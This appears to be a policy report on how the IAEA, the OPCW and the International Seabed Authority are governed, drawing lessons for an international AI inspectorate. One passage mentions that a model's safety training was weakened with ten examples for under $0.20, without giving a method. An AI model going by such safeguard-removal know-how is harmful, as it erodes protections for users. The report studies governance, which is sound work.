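The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, which the Agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation. It has since let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not into the bombed ones. The Agency therefore cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

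Iran's government has long accused Western powers of using the Agency against it. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, makes this charge in the title of *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026). After the September vote, Iran's mission called the resolution political and complained that the Board had not adopted it by consensus. In November, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the lost inspections meant blaming the victim of an attack, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

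Iran complained to other members in November that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it would not use this information for further attacks. In the same statement, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran mentioned an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

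The Agency has answered mainly by pointing to Iran's duties. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation". Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential November report in which the Agency wrote that it could resume inspections at short notice and suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. The Agency also admitted in the report that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about in June 2025. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

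The Board had already praised the Agency's work on Iran as "professional, independent and impartial" in a November 2025 resolution (IAEA, 2025). This praise is weak evidence, because the states that Iran accuses of bias helped write Board resolutions on Iran.

Iran's case is much stronger on the leak of information than on bias. Even if inspectors told the truth, a government might hesitate to show its surviving sites to a board that includes a country at war with it. But Iran also has an obvious reason to keep inspectors away from uranium it may want to keep, and its offer to resume inspections depends on a wider diplomatic deal. By November, members of its parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

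### How far advanced states control the Agency

The reserved seats do not by themselves give the advanced states control, because those states hold 13 of the 35 votes and disagree with one another about Iran. The seats also seem hard to do without, since the Agency needs the technology and cooperation of states with large nuclear industries. The more serious effect is that a few governments attend every meeting for decades, while most others leave after two years, just as they have learned the issues.

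Some members gain influence beyond their votes by supplying intelligence. The Statute asks members to share information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so each government decides what to pass on. Documents that Israel took from an archive in Tehran in 2018 helped lead inspectors to the undeclared Iranian sites. The inspectors then took their own samples and found traces of uranium, so the Agency had physical evidence and did not have to rely on Israel's word alone. Taking samples protects the Agency against false tips but does much less against selective ones, because states with good intelligence services can direct attention to their rivals and away from their friends.

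Members pay for inspections mainly through assessed contributions, which makes it harder for a donor to buy or stop an inspection. The assessment scale follows the UN's, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. Under the Statute, voluntary contributions go into a general fund, which the Board uses with the Conference's approval. In practice, donors also pay for particular projects, which gives them some say over what the Agency does beyond its core budget.

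The unequal duties are the strongest evidence that powerful states shaped the system in their own favour. The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons do not have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, and the same five hold the vetoes in the Security Council. Israel, which never joined the NPT, has no duty to open its whole programme to inspectors either. So when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites that the Agency was supposed to monitor, the non-compliance procedure applied only to Iran.

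The members of the NPT openly agreed to unequal duties, so calling this capture would be too simple. The Agency's purpose under that treaty is to stop more states from getting the bomb, and it can pursue this honestly while leaving existing arsenals alone. An AI body founded to restrain every frontier developer could not justify exempting some of them on these grounds.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Supporters of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA want different things from it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues called for such a body in 2023 to oversee the most advanced systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to be able to stop dangerous training runs, and they cite the nuclear regime as one of their models. Their plan would register AI chips, check who buys them and build limits on computation into the hardware. Gomes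 (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes an institution that works like the IAEA for nearly the opposite reason, which is to keep poorer countries' access to models they can download and adapt. Gomes hopes that checks built into chips would make this safer.

All these plans treat computing power, or compute, as the closest thing AI has to uranium. The comparison is partly apt because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few countries have. Gomes cites estimates that the United States holds roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Inspectors could also visit large data centres much as they visit reactors.

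The Agency can weigh a stock of uranium and notice if some is missing, but a trained model is a file, and copying it removes nothing from the original. Altering a copy can also be cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. An inspectorate might control how a model is created and still have little control over it once the file is public. Chips are physical, but they have thousands of harmless uses, so an inspector who counts them still does not know what their owners are doing with them.

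The limits would also need regular revision. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI capability, so any fixed limit soon becomes too generous. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. That panel would be a natural target for capture. If revisions needed two-thirds of a 35-member board, 12 states could block them to protect their companies.

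Another difference that critics raise in Hatz's review is that private companies lead AI development. The IAEA deals with governments, which can usually order a reactor operator to admit inspectors. A government could give an AI company the same order, but it might depend on that company to explain what the inspectors would be looking at.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite such differences, because even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI offers lessons, and the early plans for international control make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar deal on AI before agreeing on what stability would mean.

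The most important difference may be who is inspected. The IAEA mostly checks states that do not have nuclear weapons, under a system that the nuclear powers helped design. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, because most of the computing power is there. If it copied the rule on designated seats, the two countries it most needed to inspect would sit on its board every year. If it also referred serious breaches to the Security Council, either country could veto any penalty.

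Iran's complaint about information would also apply to inspections of data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. A government that expected such attacks would be reluctant to tell inspectors where its data centres are and how they are laid out if its rivals could read the reports. The IAEA's Statute already forbids staff to disclose confidential information, but it does not settle how much the Board should see. An AI treaty could keep site details within the secretariat, give the council only the findings and the evidence needed to judge them, and treat an attack on an inspected site as a breach in its own right.

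## The chemical weapons inspectorate and its director's removal

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, is in one way a closer parallel to an AI inspectorate than the IAEA is, because many of the sites it inspects are ordinary factories owned by private companies. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Convention forbids every member to make, keep or use chemical weapons, so even the United States and Russia had to destroy their stockpiles, whereas the NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons.

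Each member has one vote in the plenary, the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. Members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours so that they can try again, and after that two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. OPCW members have voted on the questions that divide them most, unlike WTO members, who almost never use their right to vote.

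### Council seats for the chemical industry

The Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the states of each region propose members for that region's seats, and the Conference elects them. Some of each region's seats go "as a rule" to the countries with the most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Seats meant for large chemical industries |
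|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The IAEA's Board decides for itself which countries are "most advanced", but the OPCW's regional groups are supposed to work from published industry data, which leaves less to argue about. The OPCW also ranks countries within their own region, so its industrial seats are spread widely. If an AI council ranked countries worldwide by computing power, its reserved seats would go to the United States, China and a few others. A regional ranking would bring in countries that have data centres but no frontier developer.

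The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance. Any 14 members can therefore block such a decision by voting no or abstaining. The 16 industrial states could block one together, but they would need the votes of 12 other members to pass one.

### Inspecting private companies

Members must declare factories that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, along with many plants that make other organic chemicals. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check the declarations, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC). Like the IAEA, the OPCW deals with governments, so each government must pass laws that make its companies cooperate. In Australia, a 1994 law requires permits for the most sensitive chemicals and punishes false statements and interference with monitoring equipment (Australian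 Government, 1994).

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and the Convention limits this risk. The OPCW may ask only for information it needs and must inspect in the least intrusive way that achieves the inspection's purpose. For many sites, its staff negotiate a "facility agreement" with the government that sets out how inspections will work, and the Council approves it. In more sensitive cases the rules allow "managed access", in which the site's operator may cover equipment, log off computers or limit sample tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present. The government must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is obeying the Convention.

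An AI inspectorate could borrow much of this. For example, inspectors might learn whether a training run exceeded a limit without seeing the model or the data. But a chemist can test for nerve agent without learning much else about a factory, and nobody has a test for dangerous models that reveals as little about the company. AI inspectors would probably have to see more of what a company wants to hide.

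### The challenge inspection

Routine visits cover only the sites that governments choose to declare. To check other sites, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out how one state can request an inspection of another it accuses of violations. The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. If the request is in order, the Director-General starts preparations, picks the team, and must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all the members, or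 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it.

The table compares this with two rules under which the Council would have to approve each inspection.

| Rule in a council of 41 | What starts the inspection | What the accused state needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|
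| Two-thirds must approve | 28 yes votes | 14 members that oppose it or abstain |
| A majority must approve | 21 yes votes | 21 members that oppose it or abstain |
| Three-quarters can stop it (OPCW) | The request itself | 31 members that vote against it within 12 hours |

The OPCW's rule is important because governments that abstain to stay out of a quarrel end up helping the inspectors. Their abstentions would help the accused state if the Council had to approve inspections. The rule is a milder form of the WTO's reversed rule for dispute panels.

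The OPCW's rule still has weaknesses. A state that controlled the Director-General might not need 31 votes to block an inspection, because the Director-General could find fault with the request or pick a timid team. The accused state may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can use this right to spend inspection time arguing over access. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless that state agrees to extend it.

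No member is known to have ever demanded a challenge inspection, although governments have accused one another of breaking the Convention many times. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have taken this obvious opportunity to demand a challenge inspection instead, and that one of the targets was a questionable choice.

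Governments have several likely reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser must explain its suspicions, which may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would look innocent. The accused state could retaliate by demanding to see a military base, and if the Council decides that a request was abusive, the accuser may have to pay for the inspection. Asking for an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days, is much less risky.

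The reversed vote stops a council friendly to a suspect from protecting it, but a government still has to make the accusation. An AI treaty could also let the chief inspector, or an independent panel of scientists, start the same procedure.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, members reappointed him by acclamation to a term ending in May 2005. The United States and Russia both supported him, according to CBS News.

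In early 2002 the United States told Bustani to resign. He recalled in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, came to The Hague and gave him 24 hours to do so. The American government accused him of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani answered the charges in writing and refused to leave. He later said the real reason was that he had been trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was making its case for war.

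The United States first asked the Council to call on the director to resign. On 21 March, 17 members voted in favor, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which any member can do with the support of one-third of the others.

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget of about $60 million. An OPCW official told the Arms Control Association that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, and many delegates feared that the organisation would collapse. Britain backed the removal. Its government told Parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of many Council members and that it was acting to protect the Convention's "long-term viability and effectiveness" (Hansard, 2002). Bustani told the delegates that they were choosing whether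 to accept "unilateralism in a multilateral disguise", according to the Sun Journal.

On 22 April, after the compulsory 24-hour delay, the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus voted against. The Conference, unlike the Council, ignores abstentions, so only 55 votes counted and 37 were enough. The 48 members that voted to dismiss him were only a third of the OPCW's 145 members at the time. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed 97 votes.

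Abstentions had kept Bustani in office in March, but a month later they made it easier to remove him. Dismissing a Director-General was also easier than appointing one. A Director-General can be appointed only if the Council recommends them, and 14 Council members can block a recommendation. In 2025 the Council took months to settle on one of eleven candidates, Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland (Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, 2025, *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship*). The Conference removed Bustani without a Council recommendation, after the Council had rejected a call for his resignation.

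The rules on unpaid dues made the contest even more unequal. A member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of contributions. Fifteen states at the special session owed that much and could not vote, but the United States could threaten to stop paying and still vote.

### The tribunal's ruling

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power to review the dismissal because it was a political decision. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, made public in July 2003, and held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political.

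The judges then set the dismissal aside. They called the independence of international officials "an essential guarantee" for both the officials and their organisations. A fixed term helps protect that independence, and if members could end it whenever they liked, the head would be exposed to political pressure. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani had not had. They described the official reason, a "lack of confidence", as extremely vague. They did not decide whether the United States had acted because of Iraq.

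The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, had described the director's job differently the day after the vote, when he told members in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002) that the Convention "establishes a hierarchical relationship" among the organisation's organs. The Convention partly supports him, because it makes the staff responsible to the Conference and the Council. But it also forbids members to try to influence the staff, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to withhold dues unless the director leaves.

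The ruling did little to undo the removal. Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, received his lost salary and €50,000 in damages. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had already been in office for about a year. The OPCW paid the damages, so all its members bore the cost, including those that had voted to keep Bustani.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no rule on removing a Director-General. An AI treaty could list the grounds for removal, require a hearing before independent judges and keep the head in office until they rule. An honest but incompetent head might then stay for years, but members could reduce this risk by making the term shorter and non-renewable. They would also need a financial reserve, because the legal safeguard may not hold if one member can bankrupt the organisation while the judges deliberate.

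### The vote to name attackers

By 2017 the OPCW could send investigators to the site of an alleged attack in less than 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). But in Syria's civil war, its fact-finding mission could report only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A separate team, run jointly with the United Nations, named the attackers. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto in the Security Council to end the team's work.

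Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. A new investigation team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one in Douma, and the Islamic State group for another. In 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

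Russia argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, which it considered a matter for the Security Council. It said that adding this power required a formal amendment, which any single member can defeat by voting against it. Supporters replied that the Conference may decide any matter related to the Convention and must act to ensure that members comply. The text favors the supporters, since members can hardly deal with a violation without knowing who committed it. Russia's complaint still resembles the American one about the WTO's judges, but Russia had no veto with which to stop the investigators.

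### Russia's lost seat

Russia sat on the Council from the beginning until it lost its seat in the November 2023 election. A region normally agrees on a list of candidates, which the Conference then approves. When the Eastern European states cannot agree, all the OPCW's members vote.

| Election | Winners, with votes where known | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
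| 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine | 51 |
| 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

In 2023 Russia fell one vote short of the minimum for a seat on the OPCW Executive Council, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Its latest vote count, reported in Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, is its worst so far. Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in its region, so it would normally hold the seat reserved for industry, but the words "as a rule" mean that the seat isn't guaranteed.

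Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said after the 2026 vote that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council. He also called the voting method unfair because it forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their opponents (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). Earlier in November, he had accused some people in the OPCW of resisting a visit to Russia to check Russian claims that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals (Sputnik, 2026).

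Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that a state that systematically breaks the Convention cannot supervise it. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* made a similar case in 2023, presenting Russia's defeat as a judgement on its invasion of Ukraine as well as its violations of the Convention. This gives Russia's complaint some force, because the OPCW's job is to enforce a ban on chemical weapons, not to punish invasions.

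### Whether majority voting protected the OPCW

The 2018 decision is the best evidence for those who defend majority voting. Under consensus, Russia could have protected its ally in the OPCW as it had in the Security Council, and no international inspectorate could have named the attackers. It is also hard to attribute the elections to one bloc. Estonia won 111 votes and NATO has 32 members, so many countries outside the alliance must have supported it. More than a third of the Council can block decisions, as Tarabrin fears, but passing one takes two-thirds.

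The critics' best evidence is the Bustani case. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, lost in the Council, then took the question to a body with an easier voting rule and won with the votes of a third of the members. Judges later found Bustani's removal unlawful. Russia's exclusion from the Council also gives it less reason to trust the Council's findings or help inspectors. An AI body would face a much greater problem if its members voted the United States or China off its council.

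The vote to remove Bustani looks like capture, unlike the 2018 vote. In 2002 a major contributor used a threat over money to remove an official whom the treaty was supposed to protect. In 2018 the majority gave inspectors more power to carry out the organisation's purpose, although the change also suited the Western states that proposed it.

If every decision had needed the votes of more than half of the Conference's members, Bustani would have kept his job, but the 2018 motion would also have failed, because it received 82 votes from a membership of 193. An AI treaty could instead set a different threshold for each type of decision. Members could extend an investigation with two-thirds of the votes cast, but could dismiss the chief inspector only with two-thirds of the whole membership and a finding of misconduct by independent judges.

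## The International Seabed Authority and voting by groups of states

The International Seabed Authority protects minorities differently from the OPCW, by sorting most of its council into groups of states and letting each group block a decision. The Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Lumps of rock called nodules lie there, mainly in the Pacific, and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has mined them commercially yet. *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (Lily, Robb and Harrould-Kolieb, 2026) reports that the Authority had awarded 31 exploration contracts to 22 contractors by June 2026. Private owners hold all or part of eight of these contracts.

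An AI body that licensed large training runs would have a job similar to the Authority's. It would have to write rules for an activity that only a few companies can carry out, and it would depend on those companies for much of its information.

### Why the founders feared rich states

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries with the necessary technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries took up the idea because they expected Western mining companies to claim the best sites before anyone else could compete. Those that mined copper or cobalt on land also feared that prices would fall.

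The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) placed deep-seabed minerals under an international authority that would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to share their technology, and member states would have to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify the convention.

Governments rewrote the deal to bring the industrial countries in. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* removed both of those duties and changed the voting rules. According to Forethought, developing countries had opposed weighted voting since the 1960s and preferred formal voting by blocs, which a UN trade body adopted in 1964. The agreement kept one vote for each state but gave the industrial countries a way to block decisions.

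The United States still did not join. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement. The Senate has never approved the Convention.

### The 36 seats and the four chambers

Every member has one vote in the Assembly, the Authority's plenary body. But the Assembly can decide most important matters only on the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees, it must send the matter back to the Council. The Council has 36 members, 32 of which belong to one of four voting groups, or "chambers". The table sorts the members listed on the Authority's website.

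| Chamber | Seats | Members in 2026 | No votes that block a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | France, India, Netherlands, South Korea | 3 |
| Large exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 |
| Developing states | 20 | Six with special interests, such as Nauru, and 14 with regional seats, such as Tonga | 11 |
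| No chamber | 4 | Belgium, Ireland, Poland, Portugal (regional seats) | None of their own |

The agreement also guarantees a consumer seat to the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994, which was the United States, although the text does not name it. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy to a consumer seat on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

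The Council tries to reach consensus first, and the organisation has taken most actions this way, according to its own brochure (International Seabed Authority, 2022). If consensus fails, a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of any one chamber can still defeat it.

Suppose all 36 members vote on suspending a company's contract, and the result is 33 to 3 in favor. The proposal needed only 24 votes, but it still fails if the three opponents are all investor states, because they make up a majority of that chamber. It passes if the three belong to different chambers.

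The same rule applies to every chamber, but it helps the small ones far more. Without chambers, blocking a proposal would take 13 votes. The investors can block one with 3 votes, while the developing states need 11 of their 20 members, only two fewer than without chambers. The four European states outside the chambers get no help from the rule and still need nine other votes to block a proposal.

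The Convention requires consensus in the Council to adopt mining regulations or rules for sharing the profits, so any one of the 36 members can block them.

### Approval by default

Applications to explore or mine follow a different rule, which favours the applicant. The Legal and Technical Commission, a committee of 41 experts, first reviews the company's plan of work. If it recommends approval, the plan passes unless two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. The plan also passes if the Council takes no decision within the time limit, normally 60 days.

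If all 36 members vote, two members of the same four-member chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 oppose. The 34 have far more than two-thirds of all votes, but only two of the four in that chamber, which is not a majority.

If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan, but only under its ordinary rule. The applicant then needs up to 24 votes and must avoid a majority against it in any chamber. If the Commission recommends approval, the applicant needs only two supporters on the Council. The Commission decides by a simple majority of those voting, so 21 experts can decide which rule applies if all 41 vote.

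Unlike the OPCW's reversed vote on challenge inspections, which protects the inspectors, the Authority's protects a company applying for permission. Industrial states wanted this rule because they feared, understandably, that a majority hostile to mining would refuse every application, however good. But if an AI body copied the rule, a developer could be allowed to train a dangerous model because the council had failed to agree in time.

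### The experts and their secrets

Governments nominate the Commission's members, and the Council elects them. The members include geologists, marine biologists and lawyers. The International Seabed Authority's *Meet the members of the Legal and Technical Commission* describes one, Adoté Blim Blivi of Togo, as a specialist in coastal oceanography who also advises Togo's foreign minister. Nothing suggests that this role has affected Blivi's judgement, but an expert who advises a government is not fully independent of it.

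The Convention forbids members of the Commission to have a financial interest in seabed mining. But a fifth of the Commission's 30 members in 2022 worked for mining contractors, according to Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022). Some contractors are government institutes, whose employees may own no mining shares but still have a reason to favour lenient rules because their employer holds a contract.

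Most of the Commission's meetings are private. Its members must keep companies' trade secrets, including data on where the richest deposits lie, even after leaving the Commission. Environmental data are supposed to be public. A company has a fair claim to keep its survey results from competitors, but secrecy makes it hard for the Council to check a recommendation that it can overturn only with a large majority.

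Money affects who can take part. In July 2026, the Authority's finance committee reported that the fund helping experts from developing countries attend meetings was repeatedly overdrawn. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind with their contributions. Only 85 member states, about half the total, sent representatives to that month's Assembly.

### Nauru and The Metals Company

A company can apply to the Authority only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for making it obey the rules. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts. Nauru (Naoero in the Authority's recent records), a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML).

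Contractors from rich countries have had to set aside explored sites, which the Authority reserves for developing countries and the Enterprise because its founders wanted poor countries to get a share. A foreign company can still gain access to these sites by setting up a subsidiary in a developing country that is willing to sponsor it, and NORI's contract covers reserved sites. Nauru may earn income from an industry it could not have built alone, but it has to supervise a company with far more technical staff than its own government.

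The parent company's home state has much less say. Canada has supported a moratorium on seabed mining since 2023, but it does not sponsor NORI and cannot withdraw NORI's contract. The Convention requires a sponsor to have "effective control" over a company in some cases but does not define the term, and members still disagree about what it means. If it meant economic control, a company would need sponsorship from the country from which its owners run it.

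Nauru's sponsorship also let the company benefit from an unusual power that the 1994 agreement gives states. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can demand that the Council finish the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan.

Nauru made this demand on 25 June 2021. According to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks, many members worried about the deadline and wanted to debate its legal effect. Some read the clause as requiring approval, while others argued that a duty to "consider" a plan must include the freedom to refuse it. The deadline passed in 2023 with the regulations unfinished, and the Council said that commercial mining should not begin without them.

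One small state had thus imposed a timetable on more than 160 others, but The Metals Company did not get a mining contract. Members that opposed mining could hold up the regulations because these needed consensus, and the company did not use the deadline to apply to the Authority. The episode is better evidence that a sponsor can put pressure on a treaty body than that it can control one.

### Companies in the room

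Companies have no votes or shares in the Authority, unlike the companies that invested in the satellite organisation Intelsat. But they can join the delegation of a sponsoring state, and in 2019 Gerard Barron, the head of what is now The Metals Company, addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. Lily and colleagues list other routes of access, including working groups between sessions and annual meetings for contractors. They conclude that private contractors have at least as much access as campaigners, and sometimes more.

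In 2024, NORI and TOML tried to add another route by creating the Seafloor Mineral Developers Association and applying for observer status as a non-governmental organisation. The association gave the same contact details as The Metals Company. Vanuatu objected that company chief executives had signed such applications, and the Assembly rejected the association. At the same session, the Assembly admitted CSA Ocean Sciences, a consultancy that had worked for The Metals Company, because nobody objected.

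The association applied for observer status again in 2025. Nauru and Tonga supported it, as did China and Singapore, which sponsor other contractors. Chile and Costa Rica replied that contractors could already take part in other ways, and Panama saw a conflict of interest. The Assembly postponed the decision. Lily and colleagues oppose giving companies this status but accept that the Authority needs their data. They recommend disclosing contacts publicly and adopting rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest, such as the World Health Organization's rules on dealing with outside groups. Such rules would matter more than observer status, since a company that lost that status could still attend as part of Nauru's delegation.

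### The contest for the secretariat

Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, led the secretariat from 2017 to 2024. Critics thought he was too close to the mining industry. In 2018 he appeared in a promotional video for the firm that became The Metals Company. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Authority had given the firm data on valuable reserved sites years earlier, before the firm had a contract for them. The Authority and the company denied any wrongdoing. In 2023 the German government complained that Lodge was trying to influence members' decisions about mining, and he rejected the charge.

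One defence of Lodge's conduct is that the Convention requires the Authority to organise mining as well as protect the sea, so its head has to work with miners. But the same person must also be able to refuse them. The head of an AI body that had to both promote and police AI would be in the same position.

Kiribati, another Pacific state that had sponsored a partner of The Metals Company, nominated Lodge for a third term. He lost the 2024 Assembly election to Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. No chamber could veto the result, and a few sponsoring states could not outvote everyone else. The Assembly was therefore a useful check on the secretariat, although it acted only at the end of a four-year term.

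### The American way around the Authority

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would instead seek permission from the United States through an American subsidiary. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. The United States is not a party to the Convention and does not accept that it needs the Authority's consent. Carvalho replied that mining outside the Authority would violate international law.

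The Council could not punish the United States, which is not a member, so it turned to the contractors under its control and, in July 2025, asked the Commission to investigate whether any had broken their obligations. NORI and TOML challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. These were the first such cases against the Authority, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the judges ordered the Authority to clarify its procedure for the two companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

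Nauru's government called this a unanimous decision in NORI's favour, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, correctly pointed out that the orders were narrow and that the judges had not ruled on whether the Authority had violated NORI's rights. The Authority responded that the inquiry remained in effect, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*.

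Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years, on the Commission's recommendation (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Under the 1994 agreement, the Council must grant an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control. Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith because data collected under its contract had helped the American subsidiary apply for a licence in the same area. France, Germany and others stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that Council members and observers had criticised the decision.

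Separating the two questions was fair to a contractor that nobody had yet found guilty. It also let the same corporate group keep its exclusive rights under the Authority while seeking to mine outside the Authority's system. The American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause on seabed mining, and the regulations were still incomplete. Members could not agree to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. The Metals Company said in November that it expected a US permit decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

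The Metals Company first sought to mine through a small state inside the treaty and now relies on a large state outside it. Better voting rules could have blocked only the first approach. An AI treaty could hold the country where a developer has its headquarters or main data centres responsible for that developer, regardless of which subsidiary signs the application. The treaty would still need some way to make staying outside it a disadvantage.

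### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

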